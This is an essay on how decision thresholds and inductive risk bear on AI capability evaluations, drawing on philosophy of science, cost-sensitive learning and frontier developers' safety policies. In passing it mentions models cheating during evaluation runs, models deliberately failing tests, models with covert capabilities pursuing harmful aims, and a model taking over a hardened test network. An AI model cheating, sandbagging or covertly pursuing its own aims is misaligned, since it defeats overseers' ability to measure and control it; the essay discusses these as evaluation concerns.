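*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) objects that scientists shouldn't accept or reject claims at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be strong enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too weak for a doctor inoculating a child. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, that verdict will be wrong for one of them. Always using the doctor's stricter standard would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to give both of them the same probability that the batch is free of active virus and let each weigh the consequences of a mistake.

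Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new AI system can operate the control software of a water-treatment plant. The developer must decide whether to add safeguards in case a saboteur uses the system, and a water company must decide whether to let the system run a plant overnight. Both can use the 30% estimate, whereas a verdict of "capable" or "not capable" would suit at most one of them.

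Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that anyone who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the claim that it is 30%, and must have decided that the evidence for that claim was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept claims about probabilities either. But he admitted that Rudner's argument was weighty and that his own view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability.

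Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, replies more practically that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote. If pathologists call every borderline growth harmless, the public may stay exposed to a dangerous chemical, but calling them all cancerous may burden industry with needless rules. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its regulation. A regulator who sees only the final count can't tell which way the pathologists leaned.

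AI evaluators also face borderline cases, such as whether to count an attack that stalled one step from the end, how long to keep improving the prompts, and what to do with a run in which the model cheated. Each choice affects the probability they report. Douglas thinks that when the evidence is unclear, the harm each mistake would do is a reason to lean one way. She doesn't think values can replace evidence, so wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

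This doesn't defeat Jeffrey's proposal, since evaluators can report how much their choices matter. For the water-treatment system, they might report a probability of 20% if they count every doubtful run as a failure and 45% if they count every one as a success. If the developer and the water company would each make the same decision at either figure, how the evaluators counted the doubtful runs doesn't matter to either of them.

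### The threshold for acting

Whether that is so depends on how high the probability has to be before each of them should treat the system as capable. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the answer for any choice between two verdicts. Let *p* be the probability that the system is capable, *C*(FP) the cost of a false positive and *C*(FN) the cost of a false negative. Treating the system as capable is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and treating it as incapable is a mistake with probability *p*. Treating it as capable therefore has the lower expected cost when

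(1 − *p*) × *C*(FP) < *p* × *C*(FN)

Rearranging gives

*p* > *C*(FP) / (*C*(FP) + *C*(FN))

| Decision | Cost of each mistake | Treat as capable above |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: add safeguards? | Missing a danger is 20 times worse than a false alarm | 1/21, about 5% |
| Either mistake equally bad | Equal | 1/2, or 50% |
| Water company: rely on it? | Wrongly relying is 20 times worse than doing without | 20/21, about 95% |

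If there is a 30% chance that the system can run the plant, the developer should add the safeguards and the water company should keep its human operators. The same is true at 20% or 45%. The developer should act as if the system can run the plant even though it probably can't. Elkan gives a similar example, in which a bank sensibly refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from someone's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, and infers that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a regulator who won't restrict a model until it is more likely than not to be dangerous is treating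 a missed danger as no worse than a false alarm.

The threshold determines which verdict needs strong evidence. Suppose both the developer and the water company start at even odds. That puts the developer far above its 5% threshold, so a pass wouldn't change its decision. To drop the safeguards, it needs evidence of more than 20 to 1 against the capability. A fail on the law firm's rushed test provided evidence of only about 2.4 to 1, so the developer would need four independent fails of that strength.

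The water company is below its threshold and needs evidence of more than 20 to 1 in favour. At the error rates assumed earlier for dependable and undependable contract readers (one in 1,000 and one in 20), that requires 60 successes in a row, or 138 successes if the system makes one mistake.

### No fixed bonus for correct positives

The formula already includes the value of being right in *C*(FN) and *C*(FP). Detecting a dangerous capability is valuable because missing it would have been worse. Jeffrey noted that a choice between two actions depends only on the *differences* between their outcomes, so *C*(FN) has to mean how much worse a false negative is than a correct positive, and *C*(FP) how much worse a false positive is than a correct negative.

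The developer can easily count the same loss twice. Suppose it records a prevented attack as a gain of 20 and a successful attack as a loss of 20. It has measured the two outcomes from different starting points, a mistake Elkan warns about, and has doubled the loss assigned to a false negative to 40. Its threshold falls from 4.8% to 2.4% even though the stakes haven't changed.

A fixed bonus for correct positives has a similar effect. An example is a rule that adds five units of value for every correct positive, when the smaller mistake in each decision subtracts one unit and the larger subtracts 20.

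| | Correct threshold | With a bonus for correct positives | With a bonus for correct negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4.8% | 3.8% | 23% |
| Water company | 95% | 77% | 96% |

A bonus that suits one decision can do serious damage in another. The bonus for correct positives hardly affects the developer, but it would lead the water company to hand over the plant when there is an 80% chance that the system can run it. At 80%, relying on the system has an expected loss of 4 units, compared with 0.8 for doing without it. The same bonus for correct negatives hardly affects the water company, but it would lead the developer to ignore a 20% chance of a dangerous capability.

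### Better conditions than an attacker's

A developer that wants to skip the safeguards should test its model in conditions more favourable than any attacker would have, because under the ordering assumption a model that fails there will also fail in the attacker's harder conditions. Barnett and Thiergart therefore require evaluators to be better than attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm and at getting the model to carry them out. In 2024 they thought this was possible in principle but that no current evaluations achieved it. They considered it extremely likely that evaluators were overlooking important threats or failing to bring out what models could do.

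Evaluators can fine-tune a model (train it further on a particular task), which outsiders may be unable to do unless somebody steals the model or the developer publishes it. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed that determined states could already steal leading models. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a state's specialists, whose abilities are secret and so hard to use as a benchmark. Such specialists may not bother with a model that is no better than they are, unless it lets them attack far more targets or lowers the cost of attacks.

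An evaluator may have the better version of a model but only two weeks to test it, while an attacker has a restricted version and a year. Neither has more favourable conditions in every respect, so the attacker may succeed even if the evaluator failed.

There has been some progress since 2024. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met a goal of matching or exceeding the hundreds of outsiders whom its "bug bounty" programme rewards for finding ways past its safeguards. It compared an automated system with bounties it ran on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. This is evidence that a developer can match one large group of attackers on one task, but much weaker evidence about a state's specialists, or about whether evaluators can bring out everything a model knows about biology once the filters are gone.

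### The inability argument

Engineers in dangerous industries often have to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote an early template for AI and hacking. It is an *inability argument*, which claims that a model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. It runs as follows:

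1. **Divide the risk.** Developers can test for familiar kinds of cyberattack. They can't test for kinds nobody has thought of, so they must watch for those after release and be ready to take the model offline.
2. **Pick the easiest dangerous scenarios.** Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technically trained person who isn't a security expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a junior security specialist could. If the model can't help with the easiest scenarios, it probably can't help with harder ones.
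3. **Choose safe substitutes.** Evaluators use hacking puzzles that require similar skills. They set a pass mark by measuring or estimating how well people at each level would do without the model.
4. **Test the model and justify the failure.** Evaluators must show that they tried hard enough for the attacker in question. For the most capable attackers, this means improving the prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little gain. They must also consider whether the model is failing on purpose.

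Goemans and colleagues list ways the argument could fail, which they call "defeaters". Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose puzzles that the model does badly on. Governments might keep some methods of attack secret, and a state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious pass marks, so that a model that passes still isn't dangerous if it does somewhat better in an attacker's hands than in the test.

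They also admit that the template treats every claim as simply true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The model might still be harmless if one of them were false, but the argument would no longer show it. A developer with a 5% threshold would need other evidence.

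Goemans and colleagues chose the inability argument because it was the simplest and developers already relied on it. In hacking, the strongest models have since become too capable for it. A developer could hardly use it for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardened network in every run.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of an argument that doesn't depend on inability alone. The part about models that might pursue harmful aims of their own rests on eight claims. Only the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, concerns limited ability. Others are that the expected harm from known bad tendencies is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic grades its confidence, as Goemans and colleagues had hoped developers would, but with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" instead of numbers. It also lists as a limitation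 that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The other claims need evidence about how models behave and how well safeguards work, which capability tests don't provide.

### When nobody can rule a capability out

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its normal protections only if the model was sufficiently far from that level of capability, so the burden of proof was on the verdict that the model lacked it.

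Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the substitute tasks. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company applied the stricter ASL-3 protections although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It added filters that check requests and answers for help with these weapons, and more than 100 security controls to stop anyone stealing the model.

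A false alarm would have done fairly little harm. The filters used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked harmless questions, and Anthropic could remove or relax the protections if later tests showed they weren't needed. When an unnecessary precaution does little harm and can be reversed, a low probability of danger is enough to justify it.

Anthropic also judged on the same occasion that Opus 4 didn't need the next level of protection, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 but hadn't publicly done so. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy. Whoever is right about the promise, outsiders can't easily check a claim that a model is below a threshold they haven't seen.

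Barnett and Thiergart propose a much stricter rule, that regulators should stop development if a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests. Whether that is reasonable depends on the cost of stopping. Suppose a precaution costs *r* whether or not the model is dangerous and would prevent a harm of size *H* if it is. A false positive then costs *r* and a false negative costs *H* − *r*, so the threshold is simply

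*r* / *H*

If filters are worthwhile above a 4.8% chance of danger, a halt that costs ten times as much and prevents the same harm is worthwhile only above 48%. The same doubtful evidence can therefore justify filters but not a halt. However, filters may fail where a halt wouldn't, and if *H* is a catastrophe, a halt may be worthwhile even at a very low probability of danger.

Anthropic's policy has since moved away from sharp thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that policy in February 2026. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that one reason was that Anthropic's biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. Anthropic called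 this a "zone of ambiguity", according to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*.

The new policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop training automatically when protections aren't ready. It relies more on regular risk reports and separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects the ASL-3 protections to stay in place for the company's models generally, so a model in Opus 4's position would probably still get them. But he calls the policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments. The company now has more discretion over how to respond to an unresolved doubt that would once have triggered a fixed rule.

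The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one at least as good. The formula helps explain this change. If criminals can already use a rival's model, holding back prevents less harm, so *H* is smaller and the threshold is higher. But every developer can use this reasoning, so each release makes the next one easier to justify, even while the total danger grows.

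### Approving a system for dependable use

To approve a system, by contrast, the water company needs to see it succeed in conditions at least as hard as those it expects, such as a storm, a broken sensor and three alarms at once. A simulator with working sensors and one fault at a time can cheaply weed out bad systems, but success there isn't enough for approval. The company also needs evidence of reliability, because if there is a 30% chance that the system can run the plant at all, the chance that it can do so dependably is lower.

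*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that the supplier should provide evidence of what the system can do and where it is known to fail. It also argues that the organisation using the system should show that this evidence applies to its own setting and justify how it acts on the results. For the water company, that would mean testing the system with its own pumps, its sensor faults and the confusing notes its day shift leaves.

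Commercial pressure tends to favour the more harmful mistake in both kinds of decision. A developer that wants to release a model gains from a verdict of "it cannot" and may choose tasks the model does badly on, while a supplier that wants to sell one gains from "it can" and may choose tasks it does well on. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends independent assessment when incentives threaten the credibility of a review or the consequences are severe.

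The company could also reduce the harm its mistakes would do. If an operator watches the system and can undo its errors, wrongly relying on it might be only twice as bad as needlessly doing without it, and the threshold would fall from 95% to 67%. The company could then see how the system copes with real storms before letting it run unsupervised. But the lower threshold is justified only while the operator is paying attention, which may be hard after six months without a failure.
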